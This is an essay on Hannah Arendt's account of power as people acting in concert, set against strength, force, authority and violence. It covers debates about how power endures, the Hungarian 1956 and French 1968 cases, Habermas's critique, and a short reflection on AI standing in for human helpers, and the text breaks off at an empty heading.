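# Arendt's Power as Acting in Concert, and AI in Place of Human Cooperation

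## What did Arendt mean by power?

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political thinker. She fled Germany in 1933, worked for Jewish refugee organisations in Paris and reached New York in 1941. She made her name in 1951 with *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, a study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes. She fits none of the usual political camps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* places her closest to civic republicanism, the tradition in which politics happens when citizens gather in public to deliberate and decide about common concerns.

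Arendt's account of power comes out of that tradition. By power she meant the ability of people to act together, and she thought it was a mistake to define it, as ordinary speech does, as a person's ability to make others do what she wants. Only a group can have power in Arendt's sense, and only while it stays together. She used "strength" for what one person can do alone and "violence" for what people do to others with weapons and other implements. If she was right to separate these things, more of one need not mean more of another, and it makes sense to ask whether AI could make every person more able while people together become less powerful.

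### A quarrel about violence

Arendt set out her definitions during an argument about student radicals and the Vietnam War. *The Legitimacy of Violence as a Political Act?* (Chomsky, Arendt and Sontag, 1967) records a debate with others at the Theatre for Ideas, a meeting place for New York intellectuals, about when, if ever, political violence is legitimate. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that violence is illegitimate unless it removes a greater evil, which means weighing the human harm case by case. He still rejected the terror of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, partly because he thought that a new society takes its character from the acts that form it. Arendt agreed with him about new societies, but she rejected the terror outright, without weighing the consequences, and Chomsky called her view too absolutist.

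The essay that grew out of this debate focused on a second word, power. It appeared in the *Journal of International Affairs* and then, in February 1969, in the *New York Review of Books*. In the *Review* version, *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) complained that political scientists fail to distinguish power, strength, force, might, authority and violence, but she did not distinguish most of them herself. Raziel Abelson, a philosopher at New York University, wrote in a letter to the *Review* that she "never bothers to explain" how power, strength, force and might differ. He offered a simpler scheme, in which "power" is a morally neutral word for the ability to get things done and "violence" is a word for condemning what someone does. Arendt replied in the *Review* that Abelson "does not believe in distinctions", and that saying the word marks an act as wrong does not explain what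 violence is.

Arendt (1970) expanded the essay into a short book, *On Violence*, adding the missing definitions and dropping "might" from the list. It is unclear whether Abelson's letter influenced these changes.

Arendt wrote in the book that universities had admitted most Black students without academic qualifications, and that these students' interest was to lower standards. Bernstein (2011), in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, defends her concept of power but calls some of these comments shockingly offensive, especially out of context. The concept doesn't depend on them, but by her own definition, the students she dismissed as an interest group were also acting in concert.

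### Power as command

Arendt believed that nearly everyone who wrote about power, left or right, had the same wrong view of it. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills called violence the ultimate kind of power. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined the state as the rule of men over men by means of violence that passes for legitimate, and power as the chance to assert one's will against resistance. The French political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel held that the essence of power is command, and that power requires only that someone commands and others obey. Mao Zedong said that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. Arendt found it odd that Jouvenel and Mao agreed on so basic a point.

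Arendt first objects that if power were effective command, there would be no greater power than a gun, since nothing gets quicker obedience. It would also be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. She took this comparison from the political theorist Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves, who answered that the law changes the quality of the policeman's force. Arendt thought him the most careful writer on the subject, but his answer didn't satisfy her because it still treats power as a mitigated sort of violence.

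This argument is rather hasty. Weber's definition of power as the chance of prevailing against resistance also covers a creditor, a monopolist or a popular preacher, so someone who accepts it need not think that the gunman is its purest case. Arendt has better evidence in the slave economy of the ancient world. Its purpose, she argued, was to free citizens from household affairs so that they could enter public life, where they met as equals. If masters had enjoyed nothing more than giving orders, they would have stayed at home with their slaves. The example is grim and proves only that some people have wanted something from politics besides command, but that is enough to show that the command model is incomplete.

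Arendt also pointed to an older vocabulary for power that does not depend on ruling. The Athenians called their constitution an *isonomy*, meaning equality under the law, and the Romans spoke of the *civitas*, the body of citizens. The revolutionaries of the eighteenth century drew on both when they founded republics. They still spoke of obedience to the laws, but in Arendt's view they meant citizens' support for laws to which the citizens had consented. She thought that as long as theorists take "Who rules Whom?" to be the main question of politics, they will treat power, strength, force, authority and violence as names for the means of ruling and see no reason to distinguish them.

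### The five words

Arendt defines power as corresponding to the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". On her account, a politician is in power because a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name, and he loses that power once the group disappears. When people speak of a "powerful personality", they are using the word metaphorically.

Such a personality has strength. A person or an object has strength independently of others, though it may show in relation to them. The many can always overpower even the strongest individual, and they often combine only to do so. Arendt thought they do this because it is in the nature of a group to turn against independence, not out of envy, as philosophers from Plato to Nietzsche had claimed.

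Arendt defines force as the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "forces of nature" or "force of circumstances". She wanted people to stop using the word as a synonym for violence. In *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958), her main philosophical work, she had herself used "force" for much of what she later called violence.

Authority is the most elusive of the five. People who recognise it obey without question and need neither coercion nor persuasion. It can belong to a person, such as a parent or teacher, or to an office. Arendt's examples of the latter are the Roman senate and the Catholic priesthood, since a priest can grant valid absolution even when he is drunk. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, which makes him a tyrant, or by starting to argue with him, which makes him an equal. Contempt is the greatest threat to authority, and laughter is the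 surest way to undermine it.

Finally, violence works through implements. A thief who uses a knife to take a pocketbook gets more complete obedience than any government can count on from its citizens. Arendt put violence close to strength because people make weapons, like other tools, to multiply the strength they already have.

Arendt warned that these distinctions hardly ever correspond to watertight compartments in the real world. She gave the example of a New York subway train whose doors failed in January 1969. The transit authorities asked the passengers to get off, but they refused. The line shut down for four hours, and more than fifty thousand people were caught in the stoppage. Officials ordinarily have the power of an organised city behind them. Passengers experience this power as authority, so they get up when a man in uniform asks. Arendt thought no society could function without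 such recognition of authority. Once the passengers withheld it, the officials could only ask. The incident involves at least two of her terms, and she held that power and violence are also usually mixed. Her five terms are therefore more useful for identifying the elements of an event than for assigning it to a single category.

### Numbers and implements

Arendt wrote that the extreme form of power is All against One, and the extreme form of violence is One against All. Power always needs numbers, while violence can do without them up to a point because it relies on implements. One person cannot act against everyone without implements, and even a tyrant needs some helpers. She followed Montesquieu in calling tyranny the most violent and least powerful form of government.

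Arendt did not use "power" as a term of praise. She called its extreme form All against One. A majority that no constitution restrains can crush the rights of minorities and suffocate dissent without violence.

For Arendt, power also depends on how many people will act, which an opinion poll doesn't measure. In the late 1960s, small groups of students were shouting down lectures that most of the class had voted to hear, and people said a tiny minority was getting its way by violence. Arendt disagreed, because the students had no weapons and the majority could have stopped them. The majority declined to use its power because nobody was willing to do more than vote for the status quo. The bystanders who enjoyed the shouting match were already, in her phrase, the "latent ally" of the minority.

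The lecture hall example also helps explain an apparent contradiction. In *The Human Condition* Arendt wrote that power is, to an astonishing degree, independent of numbers and means, since a small but well-organised group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. Twelve years later she wrote that power always needs numbers. She doesn't reconcile the two statements. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that power requires several people who stay together, and that their organisation determines how much they can do, so a crowd that can't organise has only potential power.

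Arendt also argues that violence can be justifiable but never legitimate. Violence is a means, so whoever uses it has to justify it by an end, and the justification becomes less plausible the further away that end is in the future. Self-defence is easy to justify because the danger is present. Power isn't a means to any particular end, because people have to form a group before the group can choose its ends. It needs legitimacy instead, which Arendt derives from the past, when the people concerned first came together.

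Suppose a village meets and agrees to shun one family. Taken by itself, Arendt's 1970 definition makes this an exercise of power, and possibly of legitimate power, because the villagers have come together and acted in concert without violence. Her earlier book offers some grounds for objecting. Arendt says there that power is real only where words are not empty and deeds not brutal, and she describes the pressure of cliques as a perverted form of acting together. The 1970 definition contains no such condition. Legitimacy in her sense therefore depends on where a group's power comes from, and it can't settle whether the group is doing right.

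### Why acting together gets a word of its own

Bernstein concedes that the five definitions seem arbitrary at first. They match neither ordinary usage nor that of other political theorists. He defends them by arguing that Arendt's idea of power belongs to a network of concepts she had been building since *The Human Condition*, and that without those concepts it is hard to see why acting in concert matters so much to her.

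In that book Arendt divides active life into labor, work and action. Labor is what people do to stay alive, such as growing and cooking food, and it has to be repeated constantly. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and cathedrals, which together form an artificial world that outlives its makers. Action takes place directly between people, without material things as intermediaries. Someone begins something new through words and deeds, and others join in, resist or take it in another direction. A speaker can't undo a speech the way a carpenter can break up a table and start again, because other people are already responding to it.

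Action depends on what Arendt calls plurality, the fact that people are equals and yet no two are the same. They can understand one another and plan for those who come after them because they are alike. But if they were all copies of a single model, they would hardly need to speak, because signs for hunger and fear would do, and action, she wrote, would be an unnecessary luxury. She calls the capacity to begin natality and roots it in birth. Each child enters the world as a newcomer unlike anyone before, and people act by responding to that beginning and starting something on their own initiative.

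For Arendt, power is what keeps the "space of appearance" in existence. This is the public space that arises where people speak and act before one another, and in which each can show who he or she is. Unlike a parliament building, it disappears when people disperse, or when they stay but stop speaking and acting.

Arendt refused to treat power as just another useful instrument. She granted that acting in concert is extremely useful for self-defence and for pursuing interests. But if usefulness were all that mattered, mute violence could reach the same ends much more easily, and people would have little reason to take the trouble to persuade each other. By acting together, they also disclose who they are and begin things that none of them could have begun alone. Bernstein calls this kind of power horizontal because it grows among people who treat each other as equals and try to persuade each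 other, whereas in the command model power runs downwards.

### A rent strike

Suppose the boiler fails in November in a block of sixty flats, and the landlord ignores all complaints. One tenant has strength, in the form of a law degree and some savings. She can write a letter that worries the landlord's agent, or she can move out. But if she alone stops paying rent, the landlord can evict her and let the flat to someone else. The cold is force, and so is the housing shortage that keeps everybody else from leaving, and nobody in the building controls either. The agent used to have authority. The tenants followed the notices he pinned up in the hall, without threats or discussion. He lost that authority one evening when somebody read a notice aloud in a silly voice and everyone in the stairwell laughed.

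Power appears when forty tenants meet in the laundry room and agree to pay their rent into a separate account until the boiler works. They hold this power only as a group. The woman they send to negotiate is "in power" only as their delegate, and if thirty-five of them quietly pay the landlord the following month, she will be speaking for five. Between meetings, little more than their promise holds them together. A landlord who sends two men with crowbars to break the locks is using violence, and so is a tenant who takes a hammer to the agent's car.

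The landlord may instead go to court, which combines authority, violence and power. The judge has authority, the bailiffs bring tools they may use for violence, and everyone who supports the city's laws gives both of them power. The forty tenants then face a much larger, armed group. If anyone asks what right the tenants have to act together, they can point to their meeting in the laundry room, whereas the landlord can justify using crowbars only by what he hopes to achieve.

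Arendt might have objected to this example because rent is an economic matter, and she assigned such matters to the needs of the household and kept them out of politics proper. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this separation blinded her to economic power and exploitation. But in 1970 she wrote that power springs up whenever people get together and act in concert, which can happen in a laundry room as well as at a constitutional convention. This version of the idea is more useful and gives her critics less to object to.

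If the landlord has locks he can shut from his phone, he no longer has to find two men willing to do the job. Arendt's definition of violence allows for this, since she wrote that the implements of violence multiply natural strength until, "in the last stage of their development, they can substitute for it". Her 1969 essay describes these implements only as increasing and multiplying human strength, so the claim that they can substitute for it goes further. A crowbar multiplies strength but somebody still has to swing it, while an implement that substitutes for strength needs nobody to wield it, and so nobody's consent. She had weapons in mind, and elsewhere in the book robot soldiers, but she wrote that weapons share their purpose with all other tools. On these terms, an AI system that writes a tenant's letters or manages her money multiplies what she can do by herself, or does it in her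 place. It doesn't by itself add to what she and her neighbours can do together, and a similar system may free the landlord from needing people who could have refused him.

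## How can power last if it exists only while people act together?

Unlike rifles, power can't be stored for emergencies, according to Arendt. In *The Human Condition*, she wrote that it exists only while people exercise it and "vanishes the moment they disperse". Yet the Roman republic lasted almost five centuries, and most citizens of a modern state have never acted in concert with more than a few of the others. If power is as short-lived as Arendt says, it is hard to see what sustains such states.

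Arendt's account of power as a potential raises a second difficulty. She points out that the Greek *dynamis*, the Latin *potentia* and the German *Macht* all suggest possibility. But people normally keep a potential while they aren't using it, as a builder on holiday can still build. If power exists only while it is being exercised, it seems to be like a skill that a builder loses whenever he stops building. Aristotle attributed that view of abilities to the Megarians, a rival school of philosophers, and thought it absurd.

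### Arrest and dispersal

In *Power, Arrest, Dispersal* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2011), the political theorist Patchen Markell argues that power can outlast action. He worries that if power starts and stops with action, the word is only a synonym for action, and Arendt had no reason to keep it. He compares two passages a page apart. In one, Arendt writes that the space of appearance disappears when people disperse, and also when they merely stop what they are doing. In the other, she writes that power vanishes when people disperse, but doesn't mention their stopping. So people who stop speaking and acting without dispersing still have power, even though the space of appearance has closed.

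On this reading, power doesn't exist before the first move and can't explain it. It is what keeps people together afterwards, and Arendt says we now call it "organization". Markell links this to two Greek verbs for acting, *archein* (to begin) and *prattein* (to carry through). One person begins, and some of the bystanders stay, join in and extend what she began, which turns a single gesture into a course of action.

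In November 2011, Markell wrote about the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square and the Occupy camp in Lower Manhattan. He objected to people calling them "moments" because he was struck by how long they lasted. The protesters in Cairo stayed through violence and exhaustion, long enough to need arrangements for food and waste. The New York camp was almost two months old and was organised without a chain of command. He ended by asking whether the occupiers would disperse when the snow came. Police cleared the park eight days later.

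Markell's distinction explains why power and action are different, and how power can survive a lull in a square or the night between two sessions of an assembly. But the citizens of a state go home, and most of them never meet, so if going home counts as dispersing, every government would lose its power each evening.

Arendt's wording in *On Revolution* (1963) helps a little. She says that power disappears when people "disperse and desert one another", and deserting someone is much more than being elsewhere. In *The Human Condition* she also says that the Greek polis was the organisation of its people, wherever they were, so colonists could take it with them. The rent strikers asleep in their separate flats haven't dispersed in this sense if each of them would still turn the landlord's agent away in the morning. But she also writes that power can remain only with people who live close enough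 together to act at any time, which is why she thought founding cities was so important.

In the Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013), William Dixon instead accepts that people disperse for a time into private life, and argues that laws, traditions, habits and institutions preserve power until they return. His account seems closer to how real states work, but it is harder to reconcile with Arendt's text, since laws that preserve power while everyone is away come close to storing it. Markell's reading is probably more faithful, but he leaves open what keeps people from deserting one another when they are out of each other's sight.

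Arendt's answer is partly circular. She says that power keeps people together, and that they keep power alive by remaining together. Each can sustain the other, but this doesn't explain why one crowd is still there the next morning and another isn't. In *On Revolution*, Arendt adds mutual promises, but says that even these aren't enough. The American colonists' promises gave them the power to get through a revolution, but to found a "perpetual union" they also needed authority, which they looked for in a higher law and not in the people. So Markell answers the suspicion that "power" is a redundant word, but he only shifts the question of why power lasts, and Arendt had already shifted it further, from promises to authority.

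### What upholds an institution

In *On Violence*, Arendt calls all political institutions "manifestations and materializations of power", which "petrify and decay" once the living power of the people ceases to uphold them. A court, for example, consists of a building, files and procedures that earlier people agreed on. It works today because clerks turn up, litigants mostly accept the rulings, and somebody carries them out. *The Human Condition* describes the start of such institutions as though the men who came back from the Trojan War wanted to save the public space that their deeds had opened, and so protected it with a city wall and laws, which couldn't have produced that space themselves.

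People create an institution in this sense by acting together, and it makes acting together easier for those who come later. It doesn't store power, so it lasts only as long as people keep upholding it. Its outward forms can last longer, as when a court keeps its building and letterhead long after people have stopped taking it seriously. This gives Arendt a second explanation for why some governments last, which is that nobody has challenged them since they lost their support.

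Arendt describes the people's support as a continuation of the consent that first brought the laws into existence. This is awkward, since nobody alive today consented to the American constitution of 1787. In an appendix she compares laws to the rules of a game. Every newcomer is born into a community that already has laws, and follows them because there is no other way to enter "the great game of the world". A revolutionary wants to change the rules, while a criminal only wants an exception for himself. A thief still expects the government to protect the property he has stolen. This explains rather well why a government can be secure in a country with many burglars. The comparison is less convincing about consent, because people who can't leave the game haven't agreed to very much, and "support" overstates the agreement of those who go along with rules that treat them badly.

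In *On Revolution*, Arendt had also been much stricter about consent. She contrasted it with mutual promise and argued that people who merely consent to a ruler, each in isolation, become politically impotent. On that view, a king's power was spurious. By 1970 she agreed with James Madison that all governments rest on opinion, and she applied this to monarchies too. Her modern cases depend on this later view.

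### "Why did you support?"

Arendt had worked out her objection to the word "obedience" while thinking about Nazi criminals. Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, republished by The Montreal Review, came after the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Defendants since Nuremberg had argued that every organisation demands obedience and no state could survive without it. Arendt thought they were confusing obedience with consent, because "an adult consents where a child obeys".

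Her argument starts from what she considers an older and more accurate picture of joint action. A leader begins something, and many others join in to finish it. However strong he is, he can't do it without them, so he is only the first among equals. A child or slave who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless, but when people refuse to cooperate in politics, the leader becomes helpless. Arendt concludes that those who seem to obey him are supporting him, and that a court should ask a defendant why he supported the regime. If he answers that he was a mere cog, the court can ask why he became one or went on being one.

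The result of this test depends on how many people refuse. If one clerk in a transport office resigns, he is the helpless one, because somebody else takes his desk. Arendt concedes that in a bureaucracy each person is treated as an expendable cog. Slaves, however, always outnumbered their masters, and in *On Violence* she attributes their subjection more to the masters' organised solidarity than to superior means of coercion. If the slaves had been able to refuse together, they might have left their masters helpless. The test therefore identifies which side can organise. That suits a theory of power, but it is a weaker basis for judging individuals. Arendt allows that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse for not taking political responsibility. The Germans she respected for staying out of public life didn't bring Hitler down, and she doesn't claim that they could have. They kept out of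 the positions in which the regime required their support.

In 1963 Stanley Milgram reported that most of his subjects, ordinary Americans, were willing to give an innocent person what they believed were strong electric shocks because a scientist told them to. This seems to challenge Arendt's account of power, though Milgram thought he had confirmed her view of Eichmann. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014), Johannes Lang replies that for Arendt submission to authority is itself a political act, since the person who submits recognises somebody's right to demand it. Lang also finds her torn between insisting on freedom and admitting that people tend to yield. In *On Violence* she does describe an instinct of submission at least as prominent as the will to power. But her point was that people who give in to that instinct still contribute to what their leaders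 do, which the experiments don't contradict.

David Arndt (2019), in *Rethinking the Classical Legacy*, reads Arendt as saying that a regime depends on its power base, meaning the army, the police and civilian collaborators, and not necessarily on the people as a whole. This reading makes her claim less uplifting but more plausible, and it fits her remark that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers.

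### Budapest, 1956

Arendt held that governments have always had absolute superiority in a contest of violence against violence, but that this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons. When they no longer are, she wrote, the weapons change hands, as they did within a few hours in Hungary.

In October 1956, Hungary was a one-party state with Soviet troops on its soil. On 23 October, demonstrations in Budapest turned into a revolution that almost nobody had expected. Dewar and Norman's *Revolution and Counter-Revolution in Hungary* (1957) quotes a Yugoslav correspondent who wrote that the whole structure of state and party "collapsed in only a few hours". Workers from the industrial district of Csepel went to the army barracks, reached an agreement with the soldiers and left with arms, according to Workers' Liberty's *A Lesson of the Revolution* (2013),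 a socialist account. A visitor who arrived on a relief truck reported in Commentary's *Budapest Under Fire* that the border guards never looked at his visa. In Sopron he met young people who looked like students and carried tommy guns, and one was driving a car that had belonged to a secret police major a few days earlier. Within thirteen days, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, unarmed crowds and a few thousand lightly armed fighters had forced out the government, dissolved the Communist Party and made the Soviet troops withdraw from the capital.

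The agreement at the barracks is what one would expect from Arendt's account, but other events fit it less well. Arndt includes Hungary among nonviolent revolutions because soldiers the government had sent against the demonstrators joined them. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *A Revolution Forestalled* (1957) relates that the secret police fired into the crowd and the demonstrators tore them to pieces. Part of the regime's power base stayed loyal, and the crowd overcame it by violence. Arendt's claim about the soldiers is consistent with these events, but Hungary is a poor example of power succeeding without violence.

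On 4 November the Soviet army returned and crushed the revolution. Arendt always accepted that violence can destroy power. But the tank crews were also acting in support of a government. Its power was in Moscow, so no change of opinion in Budapest could disarm them. Communists then governed Hungary for more than thirty years. In Arendt's terms, either they won enough support at home, or they relied on Soviet power, or nobody challenged them.

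Arendt's *Totalitarian Imperialism* (1958) recalls the women in black who walked in silence through occupied Budapest, publicly mourning the dead of the Hungarian revolution, and notes that people commemorated the revolution again a year later. The Hungarians could no longer govern anything, but on Markell's reading they still had a little power because they were still together after the action itself had stopped.

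### Paris, 1968

France in May 1968 was a constitutional republic, and no army defected. According to Arendt, students who only meant to challenge a rigid university system tested the whole political system without knowing it, and it disintegrated. She called this a textbook case of a revolutionary situation that did not become a revolution, because nobody except President Charles de Gaulle was prepared to seize power and the responsibility that goes with it. De Gaulle left Paris to see General Jacques Massu and other French commanders in Germany.

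Arendt thought that de Gaulle went to ask his generals for their support, and that in return he agreed to the public rehabilitation of his enemies. In the command model, a president simply gives his generals orders, but she remarked that if commands had been enough, de Gaulle could have stayed in Paris. General Raoul Salan, who had helped lead a putsch against him over Algeria in 1961, received an amnesty. Georges Bidault, a former prime minister who had opposed Algerian independence, came home from exile, and so did a Colonel Lacheroy, whom some people called the "torturer in Algeria".

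Arendt says in an appendix that the purpose of de Gaulle's visit is controversial and that little is known about the negotiations. She inferred the bargain from the concessions that followed, but those might have been a bid for right-wing votes in the June election, and de Gaulle may have made the trip because he had lost his nerve and wanted reassurance from an old soldier. Still, he would have had less reason to go if he had felt sure of his army, so the trip is better evidence for her view than the list of people he pardoned.

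Her claim that the system disintegrated is more doubtful. She gives the students too much credit, since millions of workers were also on strike. And at the end of May a huge crowd marched through Paris in support of de Gaulle, whose party then won the election by a landslide. Arendt's example of the disrupted lecture, where the majority had power but declined to use it, suggests that a similar majority in Paris had been looking on and now began to act. If so, the government's power had been dormant for some weeks but had not disintegrated.

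### Regimes that nobody has tested

Arendt concluded that "utterly impotent regimes" can last a long time, either because nobody tests their strength or because they are lucky enough not to lose a war. Their disintegration often shows only in a direct confrontation, and even then some group has to be ready to take over. If she is right, we can tell little about whether a regime still has power from its fully staffed ministries and well-stocked arsenals. We should also expect a regime without power to fall suddenly when it does fall, to opponents who look far too weak to bring it down.

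This account risks fitting every outcome. If a regime falls, its support had already gone, and if it survives, it either has support or hasn't been tested yet. Even the speed of events in Budapest has two possible explanations. Soldiers and officials may have stopped supporting the government years earlier and hidden their views out of fear, in which case the regime looked intact after its power had gone. Or they may have been ready to do their duty on the morning of 23 October and changed their minds when they saw others changing theirs, in which case the regime was as powerful as it looked until that day. Arendt's language favours the first explanation, but a quick collapse is equally good evidence for both.

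Arndt's narrower reading makes the prediction easier to test, because an observer can check before a crisis whether conscripts are deserting, officers are passing on orders and officials are still doing their work. On this reading, a regime that went on ruling for years after most of its own soldiers, police and officials had stopped cooperating would count against Arendt. Hungary and France can't settle whether she is right, because she chose those examples herself. Settling it would require a record of many uprisings, including those that failed.

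## Why did Habermas think Arendt's concept of power too narrow?

Arendt explained both Budapest and Paris by asking whether people still supported their governments. She said less about how people come to support a government, or whether they would still support it if they were better informed. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who had learned a great deal from her but was slow to acknowledge it, thought this was a serious gap.

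Habermas led the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a tradition of social criticism with Marxist roots. He was fifteen when the war ended, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he learned about the Nazis' crimes from radio broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials and films about the camps. His first book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), described how citizens debated public affairs in coffee houses, journals and public meetings, and how these forums later decayed. Verovsek (2019), in *A Case of Communicative Learning?*, notes that the book names Arendt only three times, although Habermas said in 2011 that *The Human Condition* had given him "essential stimuli" for it.

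Habermas wrote an essay on Arendt's idea of power in 1976, the year after she died. It appeared in English in 1977 as *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power* and is included in *Perfiles filosófico-políticos*, the Spanish edition of his philosophical portraits.

### What Habermas took from Arendt

Habermas sided with Arendt against Weber on where power comes from. Weber starts from a person, or a group that acts like one, pursuing a goal. If success depends on what someone else does, that person or group needs a means of influencing them, such as threatening them or cleverly rearranging their options. Weber calls control over such means power. Arendt starts from people who talk until they agree on something to do together. Habermas summed up her kind of power as "the potential of a common will formed in noncoercive communication".

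Weber's agent may also talk to people, but only as far as it helps him. Habermas didn't count an agreement as real if one side sought it only to exploit it. Real agreement rests on convictions, and people can be sincerely convinced only by what they take to be good reasons. Even a manipulator who plants a false belief has to make it look reasonable to the person he is deceiving.

Habermas also thought Arendt could solve a problem that the American sociologist Talcott Parsons could not. Parsons compared power to credit. He thought political leaders could expand it by awakening new demands in voters that only a more active government can satisfy, but he admitted that sound leadership can be close to reckless overextension. Habermas doubted that Parsons could tell them apart. On Arendt's account, leaders who win support by pressure or manipulation haven't increased power, because power grows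 only when people reach agreement without coercion.

Some of Arendt's defenders think that even this praise misrepresents her. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, objects that Habermas counts manipulation and even persuasion as what she called violence, although neither needs implements. Arendt considered persuasion the typical way for political communities to conduct their affairs. Kenney also cites David Luban's complaint that Habermas puts communication where Arendt had put action. In the rent strike, for example, the forty tenants have power because they pay into the separate account, which they can do without sharing a conviction. One tenant may want to punish the landlord while her neighbour only wants a warm bathroom.

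The title of Margaret Canovan's *A Case of Distorted Communication* (1983) uses Habermas's own vocabulary to criticize him. Verovsek counts the paper among the readings that contrast Arendt's politics of contest with Habermas's more rationalistic theory. If these critics are right, Habermas borrowed a more harmonious version of Arendt's idea than the one she held, then criticized that version as too harmonious.

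### Winning power and using it

Habermas argued that generating power is only part of politics. People also compete for power that already exists, and the winners use it to make decisions that bind everyone else. This competition is largely what he calls strategic action, in which people try to succeed against or through others instead of seeking agreement with them. A prime minister who calls an election to catch her rivals unprepared is acting strategically, and so is a union that strikes when the employer has many orders to fill.

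Habermas thought Arendt left strategy out of politics because she took war as her model of it. The Greeks fought outside the city walls, and a general uses weapons much as a craftsman uses tools, so she could treat strategy as a kind of making that took place outside politics. But strategy is a way of dealing with other people and requires a rival, whereas a craftsman can make a table alone. Greek citizens also used strategy inside the walls when they competed for office. Modern states have made it a regular part of politics by permitting opposition parties and legalising labour disputes.

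He had a similar complaint about economic questions. Arendt wanted to keep social policy out of politics, and Habermas thought no modern society could do that. She also admired the councils that ordinary people set up during revolutions, but blamed the French Revolution for bringing poverty into politics. In an earlier review of *On Revolution*, Habermas had noted that the councils mostly came out of revolutions like the French one, while in America Thomas Jefferson only dreamed of them.

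Kenney replies that Habermas mistakes Arendt's analytical distinctions for categories that sort real events. Arendt had warned against this, and when she wrote about actual wars she looked for power as well as violence. She also saw politics as competitive, which is one reason she ranked courage so high among the political virtues. On Kenney's reading, a contest is political when the competitors show who they are and bring about something new. Someone who merely manoeuvres is treating other people as objects that have wills.

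This answers the charge that Arendt saw politics as nothing but friendly discussion. It doesn't quite answer Habermas, because much of politics is manoeuvring, and none of her five terms covers it. If she was right about de Gaulle's visit to Germany, he got the generals' support in exchange for pardons. He used no violence against them, and there is no sign that they came to share a conviction. Arendt could call the result support, but she had no word for the bargain that produced it. Habermas's objection therefore stands, though it only requires her to add to her account. He himself conceded that contests for office neither create nor sustain the institutions to which those offices belong.

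### Sincere agreement to something harmful

A more damaging objection starts from a belief Arendt shared, that political rule lasts only if people recognise it as legitimate. Yet few governments in history have rested on an opinion that citizens formed together in open debate. Habermas thought one could reconcile these facts by supposing that institutions contain "structural violence". This unnoticed violence blocks the communication in which people would form and spread convictions about who should rule. They still form convictions, without feeling any pressure, but these convictions are illusions. When people act on them together, they generate real power, which can work against them once it takes the form of institutions.

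Suppose the tenants in the block of sixty flats get all their news about the building from the agent's newsletter. The agent tells them that the owner has no money and that tenants who withhold rent always lose their homes, but leaves out the law that obliges the owner to repair the boiler. The tenants meet, talk for two hours without anybody threatening them, and unanimously agree to pay a surcharge. By Arendt's 1970 definition, they have acted in concert. Her earlier remark that power is real only where words are not empty doesn't rule the case out, because the tenants all mean what they say.

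Kenney finds structural violence a much murkier concept than Arendt's concept of power, which Habermas wanted to correct with it. He asks why anybody should call something "violence" if it doesn't appear as violence, how an observer could detect it if it works unnoticed, and whether unblocked communication exists at all. He thinks Arendt can explain durable bad governments without the concept of structural violence. A government needs only more support than any rival organisation has, so it can survive even if the majority is passive. Hated rulers also often have more support than their enemies like to admit. Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator, won about 45% of the vote in the 1988 plebiscite that ended his rule.

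Kenney is right about the word "violence", because if a misleading newsletter counts as violence, Arendt's distinction between persuading people and breaking down their doors becomes hard to keep. But his explanation leaves room for what Habermas was describing. Kenney grants that a government can rule more easily by restricting public space, because its opponents then find it harder to organise. The size of Pinochet's vote also doesn't explain why people voted for him.

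Habermas's defenders can also partly meet the demand for a test. An outsider can find out whether the agent left something out of the newsletter without judging the tenants' beliefs. She can also show the tenants the law and see whether they still want to pay. Checks like these work when somebody has withheld a particular fact. They work much less well on a whole outlook that people have grown up with, which is the case theorists of ideology usually have in mind.

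### Opinion, truth and promises

Habermas wanted a stronger standard than this, one that could separate illusory convictions from sound ones, and he thought Arendt had made it impossible. She held that political opinions are never self-evident, and that people form them by looking at a question from many conflicting standpoints until they reach a more impartial view. Habermas thought this closely resembled testing whether everyone could accept a rule, which people can argue about and get wrong. He thought she refused to treat political opinion this way because she had an outdated idea of knowledge, in which only final certainty counts. Since she couldn't base the power of shared opinion on good reasons, she based it on people's ability to make and keep promises, which Habermas saw as a retreat to the old theory of the social contract.

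Arendt had reasons for keeping truth separate from politics. Kenney explains that she saw an ideology as a single opinion whose believers claim to know the hidden laws of history. Movements that tried to put an ideology into practice first treated facts as matters of opinion, and then declared one opinion to be the truth. She thought people were safest from this when they held many different opinions and formed them in open debate. Kenney doubts that a standard for judging which convictions are true would protect them better, since the standard might itself be ideological, and somebody would still have to make everyone else accept it.

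That is a good argument against giving anyone the job of certifying opinions. But variety alone doesn't help the tenants, who could hold sixty different opinions about the surcharge and base all of them on the same newsletter. Arendt's distinction between facts and opinions helps more, because it lets her say that the agent deceived the tenants about the law. But if they knew the law and still felt they owed the owner a sacrifice, she couldn't call them deluded, and Habermas wanted to allow for that kind of delusion.

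His complaint about the contract is weaker. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), Jeffrey Champlin objects that Habermas overlooks the difference between a promise and a contract. Kenney finds evidence for this in *On Revolution*, where Arendt distinguishes mutual promise from consent to a ruler, which modern theorists had treated as one social contract. The promises she had in mind were specific and limited, and had to be renewed. They don't require a common will, since people who want different things can keep the same promise.

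Habermas did describe Arendt's contract as one between free and equal people, so he hadn't confused it with submission. He objected that she relied on the promise where she should have relied on reasons. This objection has some merit, because a promise can hold people together however badly informed they were when they made it. If the tenants promise each other to pay the surcharge, they may keep that promise as faithfully as they would have kept a promise to strike.

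### Communicative power

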